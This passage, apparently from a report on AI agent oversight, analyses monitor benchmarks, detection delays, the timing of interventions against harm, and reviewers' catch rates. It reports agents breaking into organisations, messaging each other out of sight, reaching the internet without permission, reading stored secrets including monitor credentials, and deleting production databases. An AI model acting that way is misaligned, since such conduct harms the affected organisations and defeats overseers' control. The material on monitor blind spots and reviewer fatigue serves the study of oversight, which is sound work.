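Language models wrote all the runs, using a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. The prompt for each rogue run specified the step where the agent should go wrong. A second model looked for that step without being told the answer, and reviewers with security experience checked disputed cases and a sample of the rest. The reviewers' agreement on the step was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

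The main measure is the early intervention rate, the share of flagged rogue runs in which the first alert comes at the step where the agent goes wrong or up to three steps later. An earlier alert doesn't count, because there was nothing to detect yet. The monitor judges each action before it runs, so an alert at the step where the agent goes wrong could still prevent all of the harm.

StaticGuard, one of the monitors in the test, searches each step for 847 suspicious text patterns. LLMJudge asks a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, whether the step is safe in context. The figures below come from 216 runs, half of them rogue, based on incident patterns that the developers had set aside.

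| Measure | StaticGuard | LLMJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue runs flagged | 86% | 95% |
| Clean runs flagged | 78% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Early intervention rate | 0.23 | 0.89 |

The two monitors flag similar shares of rogue runs, but their early intervention rates differ by a factor of almost four. Accuracy also clearly separates the two monitors in Felicia and colleagues' results, although they claim that it doesn't show the gap. StaticGuard's high number of false alarms would have ruled it out without any measure of timing.

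StaticGuard scored low mainly because harmless code matched its patterns, not because its alerts were late. On average, its first alert came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Flagging every run at a random step would score about the same, 0.24. Someone who stopped the agent at each alert would prevent many of the rogue actions but also stop most of the clean runs.

The early intervention rate counts only the rogue runs that a monitor flags. Multiplying it by the share of rogue runs flagged gives the rate of timely alerts across all rogue runs, which was about 85 per cent for LLMJudge and about 20 per cent for StaticGuard.

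LLMJudge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. It flagged only 62 per cent of the rogue runs, with an early intervention rate of 0.59 (against 0.26 for StaticGuard), so it gave a timely alert in about 37 per cent of rogue runs. It also flagged 36 per cent of the clean runs. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because the larger one shares its templates with the runs used to develop the detection patterns, which they say made its clean runs unusually hard for LLMJudge. That might explain the extra false alarms, but it can't explain why LLMJudge missed so many more rogue runs, so the score of 0.89 may be optimistic.

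Timing also depended on the length of the run and on how soon an alert had to come to count as early. On the larger set, LLMJudge's early intervention rate was 0.71 in runs of 3 to 8 steps but 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20. When an alert had to come within one step instead of three, the rate across all lengths was only 0.34. Real coding sessions can be far longer than 20 steps, and their logs are messier than these generated ones.

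Three security engineers who read 100 rogue runs step by step reached a joint early intervention rate of 0.92. This suggests that attentive experts can spot the right moment to intervene, but the sample contained no clean runs, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Few supervisors read every step as these engineers did.

The base-rate problem applies here too, since the share of alerts that are real falls as rogue runs become rarer. In the test's largest collection, 8.1 per cent of runs are rogue. At that rate, about 60 per cent of LLMJudge's alerts would be real, compared with 9 per cent of StaticGuard's. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2 per cent of LLMJudge's alerts would be real.

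### How long detection took in 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached real organisations' computers during security tests. The longest-running public record concerns OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table gives the dates for that incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Google. Where a discovery date begins with "by", the organisation may have known earlier, so the time to discovery is an upper limit.

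| Who discovered it | Onset | Discovery | Public disclosure | Onset to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as victim | 11 July | by 13 July | 16 July | about 2 days |
| OpenAI, as developer | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | up to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | by 9 September | 9 September | up to 8 months |
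| Google, three organisations | May | by late July | September | up to 3 months |

The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's own technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company cut off access on 13 July. The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The other Anthropic dates and the Google dates come from Raftari, who relied on company statements and press reports and treats the Google case as provisional.

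The victim and the developer found out at different times. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days, even though it spread over a weekend. It found the intrusion by combining several weak signals, and has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. When it published its notice, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. It could block them from its own systems but had no way to shut them down.

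OpenAI could switch the agents off but didn't know they were involved. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. Investigators made the connection the next day, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials and asking the company about them. OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover that it had agents to override, although Hugging Face had publicly described the attack on the fifth day.

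The nine days run from the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. An earlier starting point gives a longer lag, because OpenAI had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
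- On 5 July, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline, and security tests resumed on 7 July.

It took almost eight weeks from 26 May to connect the agents' behaviour with its consequences. People had read some of the traces the agents left, and alarms had gone off, one of them two weeks before the break-in. The delay came mostly at the fourth step. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes that with hindsight some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it is now writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate.

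The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Staff on call had to judge the June alert alongside any others they were receiving, and the base-rate calculation shows why dismissing an alarm can be reasonable. Little independent evidence is available about those weeks. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

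Less than three hours after the alert of 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If the agents had obtained those credentials earlier, they might have been able to interfere with the monitor before it raised an alarm.

The much longer lags at Anthropic and Google don't necessarily mean those companies were watching less closely. Raftari describes Google's model as stopping by itself in all three cases, and a brief intrusion leaves less to notice. Anthropic's fourth case is harder to excuse, because staff found it only when they examined sessions that the company's first review had left out.

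That case also shows why the table understates how long severe faults go unnoticed. The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually discovered, and those with the longest lags are the least likely to have been discovered so far. A fault that began in June 2026 and stayed hidden for as long as Anthropic's January case would not appear in any such table until early 2027. The table probably also omits small incidents that staff caught within minutes, but those rarely do severe harm.

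## Response: whether the intervention arrives before the harm

Once someone knows about a fault, an override still has to take effect before the harm occurs, so its value depends on how often it works in time. Both the time oversight takes and the time until harm vary from one fault to the next. A supervisor may notice one fault within seconds and another only after hours, and one bad command may destroy data immediately while another does no damage for an hour.

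### The simplest case

Let μ (mu) be the rate at which harm arrives after a fault, and ν (nu) the rate at which oversight arrives, including both detection and response. If harm takes an average of 10 minutes and oversight an average of 5, μ is 0.1 per minute and ν is 0.2 per minute. Assume the two times are independent and exponentially distributed. With an exponential distribution, the chance that an event happens in the next second, if it hasn't happened yet, doesn't depend on how much time has already passed.

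In any short interval dt, harm arrives with probability μ × dt and oversight with probability ν × dt. If one of them has just arrived, the chance that it was oversight is therefore ν / (μ + ν). The rates never change, so this is also the overall chance that oversight comes first. An intervention that comes first then works with probability r, its reliability. The share of harms that still occur is

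residual share = 1 − r × ν / (μ + ν)

If oversight arrives before the harm in two thirds of cases and works in 90 per cent of those (r = 0.9), it prevents 60 per cent of the harms.

| Change | Oversight comes first | Residual share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 40% |
| Oversight takes 2.5 minutes instead of 5 | 80% | 28% |
| Reliability is 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 67% | 34% |
| Both | 80% | 21% |

Here, acting twice as fast removes 12 percentage points of risk, while a stop mechanism that fails a tenth as often removes only 6.

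Even an instant intervention leaves a residual share of 1 − r, which is 10 per cent in the example, and a perfectly reliable one at the example's speed leaves μ / (μ + ν), or a third. With a reliability of 0.9, a team therefore could not reach a residual share of 5 per cent at any speed. With a reliability of 0.99 it could, but only by cutting the average time from fault to working intervention from 5 minutes to about 25 seconds.

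Which improvement helps more depends on the starting point. If oversight takes 30 seconds on average, the residual share is 14 per cent. Halving the time again reduces it to 12 per cent, whereas raising reliability to 0.99 reduces it to 6 per cent.

Slowing the harm works as well as speeding up the response, because only the ratio between the two average times matters. Doubling the average time to harm from 10 minutes to 20 gives the same residual share, 28 per cent, as halving the average oversight time. If a storage service kept deleted files recoverable for a day, an overseer who needed 5 minutes on average would almost never be late, and the residual share would fall nearly to the 10 per cent floor.

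### Why averages are not enough

The 40 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that both times are exponentially distributed. In every row of the next table, harm takes 10 minutes on average, oversight takes 5, and the reliability is 0.9.

| Time to harm | Oversight time | Oversight is late | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | Always 5 minutes | 0% | 10% |
| Always 10 minutes | Exponential | 14% | 22% |
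| Always 10 minutes | 1 minute in four cases of five, 21 minutes in the fifth | 20% | 28% |
| Exponential | Exponential | 33% | 40% |
| Exponential | Always 5 minutes | 39% | 45% |

With the same two averages, the residual share can range from 10 to 45 per cent. A company that reports only its average response time therefore discloses very little about how often its response will be late.

In the last row, a perfectly steady response does worse than a variable one because some harms arrive within a minute or two. An overseer who always takes 5 minutes misses all of those, while one who is sometimes very quick catches a few. Variation can help even more when the average response is slower than the harm. If harm always came after 4 minutes, an overseer who always took 5 would prevent nothing, but one whose times averaged 5 minutes and followed the exponential pattern would prevent about half.

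The exponential pattern makes oversight look slightly more effective than it is, because it allows for interventions that take almost no time. Real oversight has at least two steps, detection and response. If each takes 2.5 minutes on average and follows the exponential pattern, near-instant interventions become rarer, and the residual share rises from 40 to 42 per cent even though the total average is still 5 minutes.

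### Time required and time available

Nuclear engineers ask the same question about control-room staff who must act after a piece of equipment fails. Their field, human reliability analysis, estimates how often people will fail at a given task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), splits that failure into two parts. The first, P_t, is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The second, P_c, is the probability that the staff fail even with enough time, for example because they misread a display or choose the wrong procedure. The overall probability of failure is

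1 − (1 − P_t) × (1 − P_c)

This has the same form as the residual-share formula. With a P_t of one third and a P_c of 0.1, it gives the same 40 per cent. The main difference is that r also covers a broken stop mechanism, which nuclear engineers would normally count as an equipment failure.

Analysts usually start the clock at the cue for action, such as an alarm, so a late alarm reduces the time available. The race formula instead adds the delay to the overseer's time. Both methods give the same result. IDHEAS treats time as a range of possible values because, as the table shows, two crews with the same average time can have very different chances of being late.

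The method also allows for time pressure, which can make people more likely to err even if they finish in time. The race formula leaves this out by keeping r constant. An overseer with ten seconds left may be less reliable than one with ten minutes, so the formula probably understates the harm from a tight deadline.

### A model with stages between fault and catastrophe

The race formula goes from fault to harm in a single step. The model by Karim and colleagues adds stages in between, such as detection and containment, and calculates the factor by which a set of controls reduces the chance of catastrophe before a deadline.

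For the warehouse robot, the factor of 1.527 means that the controls remove 1 − 1/1.527 of the risk, or about a third. In a second scenario, a bank's AI agent processes loan documents, including one that someone has corrupted. The factor there is 1.339, so the controls remove only about a quarter of the risk. But the remaining probability of catastrophe is 0.223 for the bank agent and 0.506 for the robot, so the factor alone doesn't show how safe a system is.

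Karim and colleagues also weakened one control at a time. The robot's residual risk rose most when they weakened response or detection. The bank agent's rose most when they weakened detection, and only modestly when they weakened response or recovery. When they strengthened all the controls together, the robot's risk fell steeply and the bank agent's fell less steeply.

These results partly follow from the inputs. The robot's risk falls steeply because Karim and colleagues chose illustrative settings in which small improvements in control greatly speed up containment and recovery. The scores are uncertain even within the model. In 5,000 simulated runs with varying inputs, the 95th percentile of the robot's risk score was more than two and a half times the average.

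The 0.75-second limit is also too short for a person to realistically intervene. Karim and colleagues list a safety interlock and an automatic fallback among the robot's controls, so the one-third reduction in risk applies to fast automatic controls. For the bank agent, the same limit covers only a tiny part of a process that would normally take minutes or longer.

Any factor of this kind depends on the deadline chosen. In the race example, where harm takes 10 minutes on average, intervention takes 5, and reliability is 0.9, oversight cuts the chance of harm by a factor of 2.5 in the long run. If only harm in the first 5 minutes counts, the factor is about 1.4. Overseers are least likely to act in time to prevent the earliest harms, so the same oversight looks weaker with a short deadline.

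### Late interventions in the incident record

Real incidents give some idea of how often people run out of time to intervene, although public records are a poor basis for statistics. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 failures in the interaction between people and AI agents. They started with 3,754 records from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections of reported harms and controversies, and searched for 98 agent products by name, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and rejected 255, mostly because the system was not an agent or had caused no actual harm.

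Two researchers then developed 12 types of failure from the cases. They also recorded whether the person took part in each of the agent's steps, which they call low autonomy, or the agent worked by itself between check-ins, which they call high autonomy. One incident can show several types of failure. Three of the types correspond to stages of an override:

| Type of failure | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
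|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a human, and control did not return | 42 | 25 | 17 |

People had too little time to react in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1 per cent of the others. Failed stops and handoffs were almost equally common in both groups, at 7 and 6 per cent. This fits the idea that delegating more work mainly shortens the time people have to react, since an agent can finish a series of actions before anyone looks. In one case, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left. In a case where the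 stop failed, an Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as rates. The databases depend on what journalists report, and the high-autonomy cases come mostly from recent years, when the agents were also more capable. The search was also incomplete. In a sample of 280 records that it had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed around 230 in all. More importantly, an incident that somebody stops in time rarely reaches the news. The 60 late cases show that people do run out of time, but nobody knows how many interventions succeeded.

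### The Uber test car

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 left an unusually precise record of the timing of intervention and harm. An Uber test car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had slowed only from about 44 miles per hour to 39 when it struck her. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

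| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar picks up the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second |
| about 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
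| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software gave the operator no warning during the pause.

A driver had less than the full 5.6 seconds to react, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. To stop short of the pedestrian, the driver had to brake within 3.5 seconds of the first radar contact. Even an attentive driver might not have seen her at first, because the car was coming out of a curve. NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and react. The operator had about one second. An alarm when the software recognised the emergency would also have come too late for the car to stop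 before reaching her.

Late braking could still have saved the pedestrian. Volvo, which made the car, simulated what its emergency braking system would have done in 20 variations of her movement. Braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a separate track test also found that the system either avoided a dummy or slowed the car considerably. Uber had switched this system off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

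An average reaction time would have been misleading because the operator's attention varied during the trip. Earlier in the trip, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She could probably have responded promptly to a fault for about two thirds of the trip, but would have been too late for much of the rest.

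The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber's safety plan relied on a person reacting within a few seconds, but the company did little to check that the person was watching. It rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, and in autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

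### Knight Capital

Uber's operator had too little time to intervene, but staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had 45 minutes and still did not stop the losses. The software was an ordinary program for sending orders to stock exchanges, with no AI, but the people overseeing it also had to act before the harm was done. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the sequence of events.

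In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that no longer detected when an order had been filled. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, when the harm began.

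When trading started, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Over the next 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff immediately saw a large volume of unwanted shares building up in one of the firm's accounts, so most of the delay was response time. The account held shares from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the unwanted ones were coming from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

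Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the system was still sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well and made the problem worse. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

The race formula can't represent an intervention like that, because it assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the harm. It also treats harm as a single event, whereas Knight kept accumulating unwanted shares. If Knight's loss had grown at a constant rate, shutting the system off after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Some harms accelerate as they spread, which makes delay even more damaging.

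A faster way to disconnect the servers would have helped little while the staff were still looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards lets staff act before they know the cause. It also leads to some unnecessary shutdowns, which can be expensive for a firm like Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

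### Deleted databases

A coding agent can finish doing harm before anyone notices. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database that a company founder's live service depended on. Wang and colleagues record that the founder had ordered a freeze on all changes and learned of the deletion only after it was complete, so a faster response once he knew could not have prevented it.

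According to Wang and colleagues, the agent in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS was doing a routine job in a test environment. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, which also allowed it to delete production data. An overseer who always needed 30 seconds to notice and stop a fault would have saved nothing. If the overseer's times had followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds, the intervention would still have been late 74 per cent of the time. With a reliability of 0.9, the mean would have to be about 4 seconds to bring the residual share down to 20 per cent.

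Even 4 seconds may overstate the time available for an override. Stopping the agent after it had sent its one call to the cloud provider would probably not have stopped the provider from carrying out the call. For an override, the time to harm may therefore have ended when the agent sent the call, before there was any damage for a person to see.

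## Approval: does the reviewer refuse the harmful request?

An approval gate at PocketOS would have paused the nine-second deletion until someone reviewed it, but it would have saved the data only if the reviewer had refused. The most important measure of a gate is therefore its catch rate, the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse. Most of the evidence on catch rates concerns coding agents, because they ask for permission so often.

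### Anthropic's tester study

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse dangerous commands, while announcing that an automated classifier would take over most approvals in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

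Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier, a language model that judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the human approved, and the humans refused 6 that it allowed. Those counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
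| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those, about 5 per cent. Adding a human check after the classifier would therefore have cut the misses only to 110. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. If human and classifier mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

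Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure, because testers already let through about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session.

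Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supported a change to the product that it announced in the same article. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made their job easier. The command was also swapped in from outside and presumably had little to do with their task, so it should have stood out.

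The study tested only one kind of prompt, a request to run a single command. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 10 per cent of those, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would show hardly any ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his blog that people who must constantly approve actions won't do it safely. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent and asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of the article's separate claims about attacks hidden in material an agent reads.

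Anthropic was more cautious about replacing people in its earlier engineering post. It tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people reviewing their own work do catch some of these actions. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Even the August article advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice assumes that these reviewers are much better than the average tester, but the tester study can't show how much better they are.

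### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The earlier post put the figure at 93 per cent. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Calculating a catch rate from an approval rate requires knowing how many requests were harmful, which is why the tester study had to plant a harmful request.

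Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence, because people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, flagged sessions are not typical, and a language model graded the harm.

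A reviewer also can't refuse a request they never see. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent whose rules were nearly as broad. For instance, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it delete files, which Python can do as easily as a shell command.

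Such gaps lower the gate's overall catch rate. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of those in the three quarters of sessions that start with approval prompts on, the gate would stop only about 10 per cent of all dangerous commands.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, so they are willing to refuse at least some kinds of proposal.

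A plan is in plain language and comes before the work starts. Users can review it by comparing it with what they wanted, which they know better than anyone else. Reviewing a command is harder because they must work out what a line of code will do on a particular computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers the least.

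Reports of real damage also include cases where reviewers had poor information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do to the files. A few involved both. In one case, the prompt was for running a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

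Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65 per cent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. The answers fit the idea that people mostly check whether the agent is doing what they asked, although misunderstandings may also be more frequent than risky commands.

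The same survey suggests that reviewers benefit from having something concrete to inspect. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, less often approved four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey can't show that the diffs made them careful, since careful developers may be more likely to read diffs.

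The 39 per cent rejection rate also doesn't measure how often reviewers catch harmful plans, because many of the rejected plans were probably harmless and just not what the user had in mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems separate refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, because a user may mean either. A plan can also look fine and still end badly. In the Reddit case, "Remove the old test environment" would have looked like a sensible plan, and the links that made it dangerous would have appeared only after work began.

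*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The contrast between 39 and 3 per cent therefore suggests that people can judge whether an agent has understood them, but it is much weaker evidence that they can spot damaging side effects, which the worst coding accidents have involved.

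### An experiment in which people refused more

People did far better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

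Participants who had to approve every action refused the seven unwanted actions about 60 per cent of the time and the required ones only about 6 per cent of the time. Without review, all seven unwanted actions would have gone ahead. Participants refused a public post about the user's travels 79 per cent of the time, but a phone call to the airport only 12 per cent of the time. They refused each of the other five 65 to 68 per cent of the time.

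Several things made this easier than reviewing commands. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants made only 18 decisions, and seven of the actions were questionable, so they had good reason to stay alert. In the tester study, only one prompt in a session was dangerous. The stakes were also lower, and unwanted actions are not always harmful. Even so, about a third of the participants approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

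A second group saw only ten requests because a model approved the other eight actions itself. The ten included all seven unwanted actions. Participants refused 54 per cent of these, no better than the group that saw all 18 requests. Cutting the number of requests didn't make people more careful here, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

The third group wrote its own rules in advance. For each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among participants who had to approve every action. The comparison is not quite fair, because participants who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, and Yan recruited some of this group later. But the group also blocked about 20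 percentage points fewer unwanted actions overall, even counting those that "never" rules stopped. All the groups reported feeling highly in control, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how many unwanted actions the gate stops.

### Automation bias and reviewing habits

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A permission prompt works a little like a suggestion, since the agent would rarely propose a command that didn't look like the right next step. People also watch a machine less closely when it is usually right (complacency) and pay less attention to a warning each time they see it (habituation), which adds to the problem.

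Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also weakens the skills that oversight needs. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. It gives good reasons to expect a reviewer's catch rate to fall over months of use, but it doesn't measure how far.

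Studies of software developers show that care in one task doesn't always carry over to another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61 per cent. Reading code is a separate check from approving actions, and it doesn't reveal that an agent has deleted a database.

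Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

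Volunteers reported their own behaviour, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing bots, duplicates and rushed answers. Skipping a close review can also be reasonable when the action is routine. Still, the results offer little evidence that warning people about accidents will make them read the prompts.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Some proposed systems learn from a person's past decisions when to stop asking for approval. If such a system treated the 97 per cent approval rate as a settled preference, it would stop asking about almost everything.

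### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the figures behind experienced users' shift from gates to overrides. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

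Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that both rates are low, and that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run uninterrupted. Neither interpretation shows what share of harmful requests users catch.

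In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. The other common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not among these five reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Claude itself classified the interruptions, so the percentages are approximate.

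Approval is also less common on harder tasks. When agents called outside tools through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### How many requests should reach the reviewer?

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A screening model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate sends the actions above a chosen threshold to a person. The rest run automatically. The reviewer's reliability on the nth review is

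reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review number C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. If C is 25, the chance is 0.5 at the 50th review and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

Turan tested this on 125 coding-agent actions chosen for their difficulty, 83 of which counted as dangerous. The table shows the escalation rate (the share of actions sent to the reviewer) at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

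| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
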